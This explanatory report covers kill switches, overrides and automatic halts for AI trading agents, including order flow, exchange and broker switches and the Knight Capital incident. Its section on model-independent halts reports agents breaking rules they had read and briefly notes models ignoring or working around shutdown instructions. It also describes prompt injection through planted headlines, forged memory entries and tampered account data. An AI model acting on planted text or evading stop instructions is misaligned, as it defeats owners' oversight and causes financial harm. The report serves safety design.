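# Kill Switches, Human Overrides and Automatic Halts for AI Trading Agents

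## How an AI agent places orders, and what there is to stop

An AI trading agent is software that uses an AI model to decide what to buy and sell in a financial market and can submit the orders itself. A person usually sets the goal, the amount of money and some limits. The agent then trades, often without anyone approving each order. Trading by computer is decades old, and exchanges, brokers and trading firms have long had controls that reject orders, cancel them or cut a program off from the market. In 2026, agents running on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, became available to ordinary brokerage customers.

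A runtime override is any intervention, by a person or an automatic rule, that replaces or blocks an agent's decision while the agent is running. A halt is any partial or complete stop of the agent's trading, whatever triggered it. What either of them stops depends on how far an order has progressed by then.

### From a headline to a position

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in prices, news text and sometimes charts, along with what it has stored from earlier trades. It reasons about what to do and passes a proposed action to an execution module, which turns it into orders. The results become input for the next round. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews designs in which several agents share the reasoning. Analyst and researcher agents prepare the case, a manager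 agent weighs it and a trader agent acts.

Suppose an agent runs a $20,000 account, reads an encouraging earnings report and decides to buy 400 shares at about $40. It sends the order as a message to the order gateway, which every order must pass through on its way to a broker or venue. A check at the gateway, called a pre-trade gate, can still reject the order before it reaches any market. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage that opened its platform to customers' own agents on May 27, connects them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents use outside data and services. The agent places an order there by calling a tool, just as it does to look things up.

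The broker passes the order on to a venue, an exchange or another place where buyers and sellers meet. Until the venue acknowledges the order, it is in flight, and the sender cannot know whether it has arrived. A cancellation can also be in flight. A market order trades at once at the best prices on offer. A limit order to buy sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and if nobody sells at that price or lower, it waits at the venue as a resting order. Each match with a seller is a fill. If a limit order for 100 shares is matched with sellers of only 40, it is partly filled. The account then owns 40 shares, and an order for the other 60 keeps resting. The fills add up to a position, which gains and loses value with the market price even if the agent never sends another order.

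Large orders push the price against the trader who sends them, so execution software commonly splits one parent order into many smaller child orders and releases them over time. This splitting can happen inside the agent, in a separate program or at the broker. It can also go wrong with no AI involved. On August 1, 2012, as Wang and Saxena recount, the US trading firm Knight Capital had 212 customer orders to fill. Within 45 minutes its order router turned them into over 4 million orders, costing the firm more than $460 million. The parent orders were legitimate and the fault lay in the router, so halting whoever had decided on those orders would not have stopped it.

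### Four things a halt can act on

A halt can act on the agent's reasoning, new orders, unexecuted orders (resting or in flight) and open positions. Each is in a different place and needs its own command. Stopping the agent's process, the most obvious step, ends only the reasoning.

The $20,000 account shows why. The agent has handed its parent order for 400 shares to a separate execution program, which splits it into four child orders of 100. At 10:30 the first has filled completely at $40.00. The second, with a limit of $39.90, has filled 40 shares and has 60 resting. The third, with a limit of $39.80, is in transit. The program has not yet sent the fourth, which will carry a limit of $39.70. At that moment the owner sees something odd and kills the agent's process.

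The account keeps the 140 shares it already holds, and the 60 unfilled shares remain on order at the venue. The third order arrives and rests there too. The execution program receives no signal that the agent has stopped, so it sends the fourth on schedule. When the price dips below $39.70, all of these orders fill, and the account holds 400 shares that no running agent is monitoring. The table compares this with stronger interventions at 10:30. It ignores fees and assumes that cancellations arrive before any further fill, though nobody can guarantee that they will.

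| Intervention at 10:30 | Shares held after the dip | Result if the price ends at $36 | Result if the price ends at $41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | 400 | −$1,540 | +$460 |
| Also block new orders | 300 | −$1,170 | +$330 |
| Also cancel unexecuted orders | 140 | −$556 | +$144 |
| Also sell the position, at $39.85 | 0 | −$17 | −$17 |

The last column is included because the owner may have been wrong about the agent. Each further step reduces the exposure, but if the agent was behaving properly, it also gives up some of the gain.

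The gateway can block the fourth child order because, in this account, it sits after the execution program. If the broker had split the parent order instead, the whole order would have passed the owner's gateway before 10:30, and a block there would have come too late.

Retail products do not always make these distinctions clear. At the May launch, Robinhood told customers that they could "pause trading" by disconnecting the agent with one tap, but did not say what happens to orders already at a venue or shares already in the account. It also warned in the product's risk disclosure that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

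### Responses, from a warning to a full exit

A system that detects a problem has roughly six responses to choose from. In order of severity:

1. Warn: a person receives a message, and orders continue as before.
2. Shrink order size: the agent keeps trading, but the gateway caps each new order, for instance at 20 shares where it used to accept 100. The position can still grow, only more slowly.
3. Reduce-only mode: the gateway accepts only orders that shrink an existing position.
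4. Freeze: the gateway blocks all new orders, and existing positions stay as they are.
5. Cancel: the system withdraws the resting orders and sends cancellations after those in flight.
6. Flatten: the system closes all open positions by trading out of them.

A kill switch combines a freeze with a cancel. Thrown at 10:30 in the example, it would have left the owner with 140 shares.

Severity here means how much of the agent's authority a response removes, and it is a poor guide to how much risk remains. A freeze also blocks sales that would cut a loss. Cancelling everything can remove a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level and may have been the account's only protection. Flattening is the only response that sends orders to the market, so the freeze must leave a route through the gateway open for it.

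A gateway in reduce-only mode, which accepts only orders that shrink a position, has to count orders that are still waiting as well as shares already held. If the account holds 140 shares and the agent submits two orders to sell 140 each, either order alone would shrink the position, but filling both would leave the account short 140 shares, which is a bet that the price will fall.

Options make the problem worse. A put option gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Wang and Saxena describe a trade in which an agent sells a put at $100, buys another at $95 as protection, and collects a net $1.00 a share. On a contract of 100 shares, the most it can lose is $400. If the agent then sold the protective put, its maximum loss would rise roughly 25-fold, to $9,900 less whatever the sale brought in. A gateway in reduce-only mode that checks each contract separately would allow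 the sale because it shrinks a position.

### Trigger, decision and action

Every mechanism for stopping an agent has a trigger, a decision and an action. The trigger is an event or measurement that may call for a halt, such as a loss of 3% in a day, a missing signal from the agent, or a customer noticing a strange trade. The decision is whether to respond and how, and it can come from a fixed rule, a person or another model. The action is what then happens to the agent's reasoning, new orders, unexecuted orders or positions.

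Two controls can share a trigger but differ in everything else. When an account loses 3%, one system may message the owner and wait, while another automatically freezes the account and lets nobody override the freeze for an hour. Requiring a person to approve each trade fits the same scheme. Each proposed order is a trigger, and the person decides whether to release or reject it.

Each part can also fail separately. A trigger can miss the problem or fire when nothing is wrong, a decision can come too late, and an action can hit the wrong target. In the $20,000 account, the owner noticed the problem and decided at once, but the action fell short.

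### How a language model changes the problem

A conventional trading algorithm applies fixed rules or a statistical model to mostly numerical data. It normally produces the same order when given the same data and settings, and the fastest algorithms do so in millionths of a second. An agent built on a language model differs in its inputs, outputs and speed.

An AI trading agent reads free text, much of it written by outsiders. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a stock position and showed them one fake headline, and all three sold everything. They did the same after reading the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. Older automated systems can also be misled by false text. In April 2013, they traded on a false tweet from a hijacked news account before anyone had checked it, erasing $136 billion of market value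 in minutes. But those systems extracted a signal from the text and fed it to a fixed strategy, whereas a language model can treat a planted sentence as an instruction and abandon its strategy.

An agent may place a different order when the same situation is run again, because language models commonly choose each word with some randomness. A small change in wording can also change the order. This variation makes testing before launch less informative and gives a monitor a less clear baseline for recognising odd behaviour. Writing for FINRA, which supervises US brokerages under federal oversight, Ruppert warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. Options add more ways for orders to vary. Wang and Saxena count five choices in an options order (direction, strike price, expiry, implied volatility and the combination of contracts),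 whereas a stock order has one besides its size. An agent that is right about the direction can still lose money because of any of the other four.

Decisions are also slow, often taking seconds. The market can move after the model reads a price and before it sends an order, and a stop instruction sent as text has to wait for the model's next turn.

In most practical systems, a language model picks the trade and conventional code handles the order. Research has concentrated on how the model picks trades. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested agents on their own trading decisions, only 47 reported how a decision turns into an executed order. Wang and Saxena examined the seven academic systems with published code and found that none had an order-execution path. Work on stopping resting and in-flight orders therefore comes largely from older forms of automated trading.

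### How many agents are trading

Robinhood's deployment is the best documented. The Information reported that by early July 2026 the company had more than 70,000 agent accounts and 27.7 million customers. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts since May. That is roughly double the July figure and about half of one percent of its customers.

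According to the same announcement, agents used Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, which is a much stronger claim. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for price checks and account queries but unlikely for trades.

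The sums are small. According to 金融界's record of Robinhood's October earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is around 0.06%, or less than $1,700 per account using the September count of accounts. An account starts empty, and opening one does not mean an agent is trading in it.

Those first accounts belonged to customers who connected an outside agent themselves. In September Robinhood announced a version inside its app that takes instructions in plain English, and it was in use by the October call. Customers of this version approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, so future account totals will mix agents that trade on their own with agents that only propose trades. Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let customers connect agents. Crowdfund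 Insider's *A New Era of Trading* adds Webull and notes that the older brokerages E*TRADE and Schwab have no such service.

Professional traders, by contrast, expected to keep their work for a while, St. Clair reported in November in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026). They cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The same month, Lyudvig interviewed the deputy investment chief of the asset manager Acadian for *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (2026), who discussed AI-driven execution working alongside human oversight. Ruppert describes slightly more progress, with FINRA seeing several kinds of agents, including those for trade execution, move from discussion into "early practical deployment" at brokerages.

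Robinhood is selling a product and the traders are defending their jobs, so neither is neutral, but their accounts are compatible. A retail customer can try an agent with $1,700 of their own money, while an institution trades other people's money in orders large enough to need careful splitting, and one runaway parent order can cost as much as Knight Capital's did.

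## Kill switches at the agent, firm, broker and exchange

A kill switch combines a freeze and a cancel, and can cover one agent, an account or a whole firm. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a futures industry association's guidance, which also covers AI, defines it almost the same way. It allows a variant that still accepts orders that reduce risk, which amounts to a cancel followed by reduce-only mode.

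Organisations differ on whether a person or an automatic trigger should activate a kill switch. FIA describes it as a last resort that a person uses at their own judgment when other measures have failed or are not feasible. SEBI, India's securities regulator, expects a kill switch to activate automatically under pre-defined conditions (*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, 2025). A customer who hears that a product has a kill switch therefore still has to ask whether a person must activate it.

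### Controls that resemble a kill switch

Four other controls also stop something, and people easily confuse them with a kill switch.

| Control | New orders from the agent | Resting orders | Open positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent's process | Stop, unless another program is still sending child orders | Stay | Stay |
| Revoking the agent's credential | Stop on that connection only | Usually stay | Stay |
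| Stop-loss order | Continue | Stay | Sold if the price falls to a set level |
| Circuit breaker | Wait, like everyone else's in that security or market | Depends on the venue | Stay, and nobody can sell them there during the pause |
| Kill switch | Stop | Cancelled | Stay |

Revoking an agent's credential, the key or password it uses to log in, does not by itself cancel orders already at the venue. CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, sometimes closes a customer's connection because the customer's software is misbehaving. Unless the customer had earlier chosen to have its orders cancelled automatically when a connection is lost, they stay active, and the customer has to withdraw them through CME's Kill Switch, another CME tool or a phone call.

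Robinhood's one-tap disconnect raises the same problem. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees testing a pre-release version of its in-app agent, states that disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not "cancel, reverse, or unwind" orders that Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ. For outside agents, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists cancelling an order among the tools that the agent calls. Disconnecting the agent thus removes the software managing the orders and leaves the customer to cancel them.

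A stop-loss order protects one position against one price move and leaves the agent free to buy more. A circuit breaker responds to price moves regardless of who caused them, so an agent that makes small, foolish trades in a busy stock all day would never trigger one.

### Four places to put the switch

A switch next to the agent has access to the most information: the strategy, the intended trade and the model's stated reasons. It can cancel the orders the agent placed if it has kept their identifiers. A separate program can send those cancellations within milliseconds, without waiting for the model's next turn. FIA encourages trading firms to build switches that can target individual trading systems. It suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to operate them, and that they may sit outside the trading application. An agent-level switch does not stop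 other agents, and it can miss child orders that a separate execution program has created.

A firm-level kill switch fits most naturally at the order gateway, where an administrator can block every agent's orders as fast as the gateway processes messages, although cancellations still have to travel to the broker or venue. The gateway can also add up exposure across agents. Five agents might each buy $100,000 of the same stock within their own limits, even though the firm doesn't want to own $500,000 of it. The gateway is less effective for orders that take another route or that the broker splits after they leave it. Most retail customers have no firm level because their agent connects directly to the broker.

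The broker can act even if the customer's computer has crashed, and it can cancel child orders that it created itself. FIA wants traders to be unable to override a broker's kill switch. At Robinhood, it is also clear which account to block. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that an outside agent can read all of a customer's accounts there but trade only in the agentic one. But a broker cannot see accounts held elsewhere. If a customer connects the same agent to Robinhood and Public, and Robinhood blocks it after a strange purchase, the agent can place the same order at Public a few seconds later. If the agent has been instructed to reach a target allocation, the rejection at Robinhood may even prompt it to try.

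An exchange's kill switch works regardless of what the customer's or broker's software is doing, and the exchange can cancel resting orders directly in its own order book. The exchange usually knows which connection and firm an order came from, but it does not know why the agent sent it and cannot control orders at other exchanges. The term "kill switch" is also used loosely. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, which covers the company's futures exchange, describes a switch that blocks new orders for a firm identifier and product type but cancels open orders only if that option is selected.

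### CME's Kill Switch in detail

CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* sets out three levels at which a kill switch can apply. The lowest is the Sender Comp, a seven-character code that identifies a trading connection. The next is the Execution Firm, which has one or more of these connections. The highest is the Legal Clearing Entity, which guarantees the trades and can do this for many execution firms. A kill at one level applies to everything below it.

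Kills at different levels are independent. If an execution firm kills one of its connections and its clearing firm then kills the whole execution firm, both have to lift their kills before that connection can trade again. The execution firm's administrators can see the clearing firm's kill but cannot remove it. An administrator who wants to stop three connections must either send three instructions or stop the entire firm with one, which is quicker in an emergency.

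The second-broker problem also arises within CME Group, which owns both the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Chicago Board of Trade. A trading firm may clear its trades on the two exchanges through different clearing firms. If the clearing firm for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses its kill switch on the trading firm, the trading firm can still trade on the Chicago Board of Trade.

Once somebody activates the switch, CME Group's *Kill Switch* promises a block on new orders in less than a second. Cancellations may take longer, and an order can fill in the meantime. CME cancels day orders, which expire at the end of the session, and good-till orders, which last beyond it. There are two gaps:

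- It does not cancel mass quotes, the bundles of buying and selling prices that professional market makers keep on many options at once.
- It does not cancel resting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens.

The second gap matters for an agent that runs overnight. If its owner discovers a problem while the market is closed, the kill switch won't cancel a good-till order, which may still be there at the next open. CME's client documentation, also titled *Kill Switch*, says that cancellation works in the earlier part of the pre-open period and during a pause. It also tells customers to confirm the status of their orders with the exchange's command centre, and describes the service as "best-efforts".

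According to CME Group's *Message Impact*, a kill blocks new orders, changes to existing orders and requests for an order's status. It also blocks requests to cancel an individual order or everything in a single instrument. Customers can still cancel all their quotes, or all their orders in a market segment, which is a group of products that share a matching engine. A market maker under a kill can therefore withdraw all its quotes but not selected ones. CME allows these two broad commands because they may cover an exchange to which the kill does not apply. Customers can also send heartbeats and other messages that keep the connection alive.

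By contrast, one filed version of the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* let a blocked firm still cancel individual orders. That seems the better design for a trading agent, since a cancellation cannot by itself add to a position, though it can remove protection such as a stop-loss. Under either exchange's block, the firm cannot trade out of a position through the blocked connection and needs another route.

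Trading Technologies, whose software trading firms use to send orders to exchanges, separates steps that CME combines in a single command. According to its guide to meeting European rules, *Trading Kill Switch MiFID II*, a risk administrator can disable trading for the whole company, one user or one account. The guide describes cancelling working orders as a separate step, which traders take in their order book, and stopping a running algorithm as another. Someone used to CME's command could easily disable trading on this platform and wrongly assume that the orders had been cancelled too. An administrator can stop a single user or account across the whole platform, whereas CME's switch affects only orders bound for CME's own matching engines. Trading Technologies' *Disabling trading for all users* explains that an administrator has to type a confirmation to disable trading company-wide, and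 that the system logs the event.

### Stopping one agent without stopping the firm

A kill switch can separate orders only by the labels they carry. If two agents share one CME connection, the exchange cannot stop one without stopping the other. To stop one agent alone, a firm has to give each agent its own identifier and attach it to every order, including child orders. The gateway should add this label based on the credential the agent used, because an agent can mislabel its own orders. Downstream software then has to copy the label and return it with each fill. If a program drops the label, anyone intervening beyond that point has to stop a larger group of orders.

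India has gone furthest towards building kill switches for individual algorithms into a market. SEBI's circular requires brokers to tag all algorithmic orders with an exchange-issued identifier, and requires exchanges to be able to use a kill switch on orders from a particular algorithm. In principle, an exchange could stop a faulty algorithm for every customer who uses it without halting their other trading.

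The system is less precise for a customer's home-made agent. Under the circular, retail investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a set order rate. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a 2025 document from India's National Stock Exchange, puts the threshold at 10 orders per second and says that all orders from clients' own software connections still need a tag. Below the threshold, this is a standard tag of twelve 4s followed by a digit for the category. An agent built on a language model will normally fall below the threshold, because it may take seconds over each decision. The exchange can tell from the tag that a retail customer's software sent the order, but not which software. To stop that agent alone, the exchange or broker also has to identify the customer, and a customer who runs two agents through one account may have both stopped.

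Positions are harder to separate than orders. Suppose one agent buys 100 shares and another, in the same account, sells 60, leaving the account with 40. If the owner kills the first agent and wants to close its position, the account balance doesn't show whether to sell 100 shares or 40. Selling 100 would leave the account 60 shares short, which is right only if the second agent is supposed to be short. The firm needs its own ledger of fills by agent, or a separate account for each agent. Robinhood uses this kind of separation, keeping the agentic account apart from the rest of the customer's money.

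### Normal, restricted and halted

A stop also needs rules for what remains allowed and who can end it. A simple design gives each agent three possible states. In the normal state, the gateway accepts any order that passes its checks. In the restricted state, it accepts only cancellations and orders that reduce the agent's positions. In the halted state, it cancels all unexecuted orders and accepts nothing further from the agent, though authorised people can still close the agent's positions by a separate route.

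| Transition | Authority needed |
|---|---|
| Normal to restricted | Any automatic rule, the owner or trader, a risk officer, or the broker |
| Normal or restricted to halted | The same, or the exchange |
| Restricted to normal | Whoever imposed the restriction, with a risk officer's agreement |
| Halted to restricted | Whoever imposed the halt, with a risk officer's agreement |
| Halted directly to normal | Nobody |

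If an automatic rule imposed the stop, the rule's owner at the firm stands in for the rule when it is time to lift the stop. The agent may ask to be restricted or halted but can never lift a stop. A retail customer has no risk officer, so the broker could fill that role.

Several authorities may act on one agent, so the system should record each one's setting separately. With normal as 0, restricted as 1 and halted as 2, the agent's actual state is the highest number that anyone has set:

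S = max(s_owner, s_firm, s_broker, s_exchange)

If the owner has restricted an agent and the broker has halted it, S is 2. When the broker lifts its halt, S falls to 1, but the agent stays restricted until the owner acts. CME's independent kills and NYSE's rule on credit limits follow the same logic. Under the NYSE rule, a trading firm and its clearing firm each chose in advance whether a breach should lead to a notification, a block, or a block with cancellation. If both had set the same limit, the exchange applied the stricter choice. It then needed the trading firm's consent to lift the block, and also the clearing firm's if the trading firm had arranged for that.

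Some systems let trading resume without a human decision. Trading Technologies' *Risk Limits* describes a check on market impact that blocks everything except cancellations, then lets trading resume automatically after a cooling-off period. Cboe's block ends when somebody resets it or when the exchange's system restarts for the next trading segment, whichever comes first. Automatic resumption may be fine after a burst of orders has passed, but it is risky for a language-model agent that has acted on a fake headline, because the headline may still be in the agent's memory when the block expires. A firm that wants a person to authorise every restart has to store the halted state in its own gateway, where an exchange's restart cannot clear it.

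### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital's runaway order router is the standard example used to argue for kill switches. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight was preparing its router, SMARS, for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was full, and never retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

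From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the fills, but that information never reached the router.

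At the open, senior staff noticed positions piling up in an internal holding account, the 33 Account. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The router stayed connected while technicians searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse by activating Power Peg there too.

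When the orders stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

The SEC found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when a position exceeded it. The main monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not display the limits, fell behind when volume was high and could not block an order. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, triggered when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but had not applied the same idea to the router.

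An agent-level switch would have done almost nothing, because the fault was in the router. The same would be true of an AI agent whose orders pass through a faulty execution program.

A firm-level switch placed after the router could have ended the episode within seconds of a decision to use it. If positions built up evenly, Knight was adding nearly $150 million a minute. Stopping after five minutes would have left it with about $740 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion and, if losses grew in proportion, a loss of perhaps $50 million instead of more than $460 million. This estimate is crude and assumes that somebody would have used the switch. Staff who could not trace the trades would have had to stop either the whole router, which handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, or the whole firm, which handled about 10%. Better labels would have made that decision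 easier. An automatic block on the 33 Account at $2 million would have made it unnecessary and, at the same even pace, would have triggered in about one second.

Knight was the broker, so there was no separate broker to step in. Exchanges could have acted without waiting for Knight's diagnosis. Within weeks of the incident, a group of exchange and trading professionals proposed an exchange-level switch, according to Gulf News' *Kill switches proposed for trading exchanges*. Markets Media's *Exchanges bank on kill switches to prevent future trading knightmares* reported that NYSE Euronext, Nasdaq, Bats and Direct Edge had said they would be ready to monitor for unusually high volumes. But SMARS was sending orders to several venues, so each exchange would have seen only some of the orders, and one acting alone would have stopped only those sent to it. Knight also normally did a tenth of all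 trading, so heavy volume from it was a weaker warning than it would have been from a small firm. The clearest sign would have been Knight's dominance of trading in 37 stocks.

None of these switches would have sold any shares, so Knight would still have had to trade out of whatever positions it had accumulated by the time of the stop.

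## Should the halt depend on the model?

Nobody could have told Knight Capital's router in plain English to stop. A language model does accept such instructions, so the owner of an AI trading agent can write a stopping rule into its prompt, such as "stop trading if the account loses 3% in a day", and rely on the model to apply it. The case for putting the halt somewhere else rests on three premises:

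1. The model may decide too slowly.
2. The information it reads may be false, and somebody may have planted it.
3. It does not reliably follow instructions in its prompt.

Any one of these is enough to defeat a halt that needs the model's cooperation. Such a halt also tends to fail when it is most needed, because whatever caused the bad trade can also prevent the stop. A fake headline that leads an agent to buy may also lead it to keep buying as the price falls.

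### What counts as independent

A halt is independent if it still happens when the model gives a wrong answer or none at all. Its trigger, decision and action must all pass this test, and some controls that look independent fail it. At the US brokerage tastytrade, an agent needs a token from a trial run to place an order. But Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* that the agent obtains and redeems the token itself, so the check confirms only that two of the agent's own requests match.

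A stop-loss depends partly on the model if the model chooses the level and separate software makes the sale. The software can sell without the model, but the stop-loss gives almost no protection if the model sets the level 60% below the purchase price.

A halt written in ordinary code can also be vulnerable if the model is able to change it. ContestTrade, an academic trading system, has a tool that takes code from the model's reply and runs it on the operator's machine. A planted headline could lead the model to write code that changes a loss limit stored on that machine. The code would be unable to change a limit set at the broker, or at a gateway on another machine with its own credentials.

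### The model may be too slow

Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several agents debate each trade. Five complete runs took a median of over 240 seconds with the smallest model the system supports and the shortest reasoning, so other configurations are probably slower. By comparison, Wang and Saxena put typical reaction times at about 10 seconds for daily trading and under a tenth of a second for conventional algorithms. TradingAgents has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but it does so by joining the debate.

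That is only one system, and an elaborate one. A single call to a fast model takes seconds. But many agents also wait between decisions. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, using prices fetched at the start of each cycle. If a halt depended on the model, most of the delay would be the wait for the next cycle, and a faster model would hardly shorten it.

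### The model may believe something false

False news can cause a bad trade, but false account information can also disable the stopping rule. A prompt telling an agent to stop after a 3% loss won't work if the figures it receives show no loss. In TradeTrap, an experiment cited in Wang and Saxena's options paper, researchers tampered with the account information that a stock-trading agent received. The agent's return went from a 0.91% gain to a 61.02% loss, and its position utilisation, roughly the share of its capital in use, rose from about 21% to 647%.

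Planted text can also contain instructions. Wang and Saxena collected success rates for such attacks on general-purpose agents, which ranged from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that adapt to their target reached 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. All these models have since had successors, and the tests did not involve trading, so the rates for a current trading agent could be much lower. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10.7% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

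A false input can outlast the event that introduced it. TradingAgents keeps a log of past decisions and lessons from them. Planted text that imitates the marker between entries can forge a past decision, which the agent may then use in later runs.

### The model may not follow its instructions

The trading evidence for this premise is thinner than some citations suggest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built the prediction-market agent Raven-Agent, cite the Kalshi experiment as direct evidence in *Beyond Forecasting*. They write that the experiment's models frequently ignored risk guidance in the prompt and that only the limits written in code held.

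The original study does not establish this. Zhang and colleagues put advice on position sizing in the prompt and enforced two rules in code: no more than 15% of the account in one market, and no trade the account could not pay for. All six models lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days. But Zhang and colleagues did not count how often a model disregarded the advice, and they attributed the losses mainly to poor predictions, mostly about the weather, which can lose money even when every bet is sized as advised. The same advice did leave room for very different behaviour. GPT-5.2's largest single loss was $124, while a test version of Grok 4.20 lost $928 on one bet.

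Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the premise more directly in *TradeGauntlet*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time, in simulated 12-minute sessions. The model traded against its own resting order in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. It never did so with a pre-trade gate, which rejects every such order.

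The reminder was therefore useful, but it would be a poor basis for a halt, which has to work in the remaining cases too. The gate reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%. Most of its rejections came from a separate rule limiting how many price levels the agent could use, so a gate that blocked only self-trades would probably have reduced trading less. Reminders can reduce trading too. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its trading without detectably improving its conduct.

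Tests outside finance show a similar pattern:

- *Policy in the prompt.* In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a benchmark that hides some relevant facts from the models, adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%.
- *Rules that agents had read.* *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care. Even among runs in which the agent had read the rule on consent, 29% had an incident involving missing permission.
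- *Rules that agents had written down.* In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), 12 open models broke rules they found in their work environment, mostly after reading them and noting them down.

In some laboratory tests, language models have also ignored or worked around instructions to shut down.

A company selling trading agents reports much better discipline. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents run by their own firm, Hygentra, over 2,627 mostly simulated trades. They found that 97.5% of gross losses stayed within the stops the agents had declared. But the model only chose each stop, and a separate engine carried out the exit, so the result is better evidence for the engine's reliability than for the model's ability to follow its own stops.

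The best reason for a halt that doesn't depend on the model is that the model may have false information. Better models would weaken the arguments about speed and obedience, but even a model that responded instantly and obeyed perfectly would still apply its rules to any false information it had.

### What published designs do

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems, selected from 127 candidate papers because each was distinct and described in enough detail to assess. Two evaluators used a checklist with fixed scoring rules to rate each system on nine criteria, four for robustness under market stress and five for security. For full credit on rapid reaction, a design needed a predefined path that could halt trading without waiting for the model.

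| Criterion | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting quickly without the model | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Containing losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |

No credit means only that the paper describes no such control, and the running system could still have one. So they also examined the code of the seven systems that had released it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each release three times, a pattern search checked the most important parts, and a further reading of the source settled disagreements between the runs.

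No release had code outside the model that enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or a limit on total losses. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent has a stop-loss strategy that the program never calls. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the release contains neither.

None of the seven releases can send an order, so the missing limits would have had nothing to block. These are research prototypes, and the danger arises when somebody connects one to a brokerage account and assumes that the code contains the paper's safeguards. A model also read the code, and its findings warrant some caution because an automated assessment of the papers had disagreed with the human ratings on 53% of judgments. The finding that no release can send an order is more reliable, because the pattern search established it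 without the model.

Systems that place orders look better. In their October 2026 options paper, Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems from public documents and code, including eight broker interfaces. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out. An instruction in the prompt earned only partial credit, because an attacker's text ends up in the prompt too. None of the 26 verifies where its text comes from or checks its market data against a second source.

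### Five limits outside the prompt

Raven-Agent shows what a separate layer can look like. It trades contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market, that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A language model can supply the probability that a contract will pay, and fixed code does the rest. The code ranks the opportunities by expected return per month, keeps up to four and calculates a stake for each:

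stake = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W

Here p is the estimated probability, q is the contract's price and W is the money available. The formula gives a quarter of the Kelly bet, the bet size that maximises long-run growth if p is correct. In March 2026, the agent considered a contract that would pay if crude oil stayed below $100 until the end of the month. The price was $0.346 and the agent's estimate was 82%, so the formula gave 18.1% of the account, or $1,812 out of $10,000.

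The formula is deterministic, but it still trusts the forecast. If the model is confidently wrong, the stake gets larger. The protection has to come from limits that do not use p, and Wang and colleagues list five:

1. A cap on the size of each trade.
2. A cap on all open positions together.
3. A cap for each event, which prevents the agent from making what is nearly the same bet on oil at $100, $105 and $110.
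4. A stop-loss that closes a position once its loss at current market prices exceeds a fixed share of its cost.
5. A drawdown halt that freezes new positions once the account has fallen too far below its peak.

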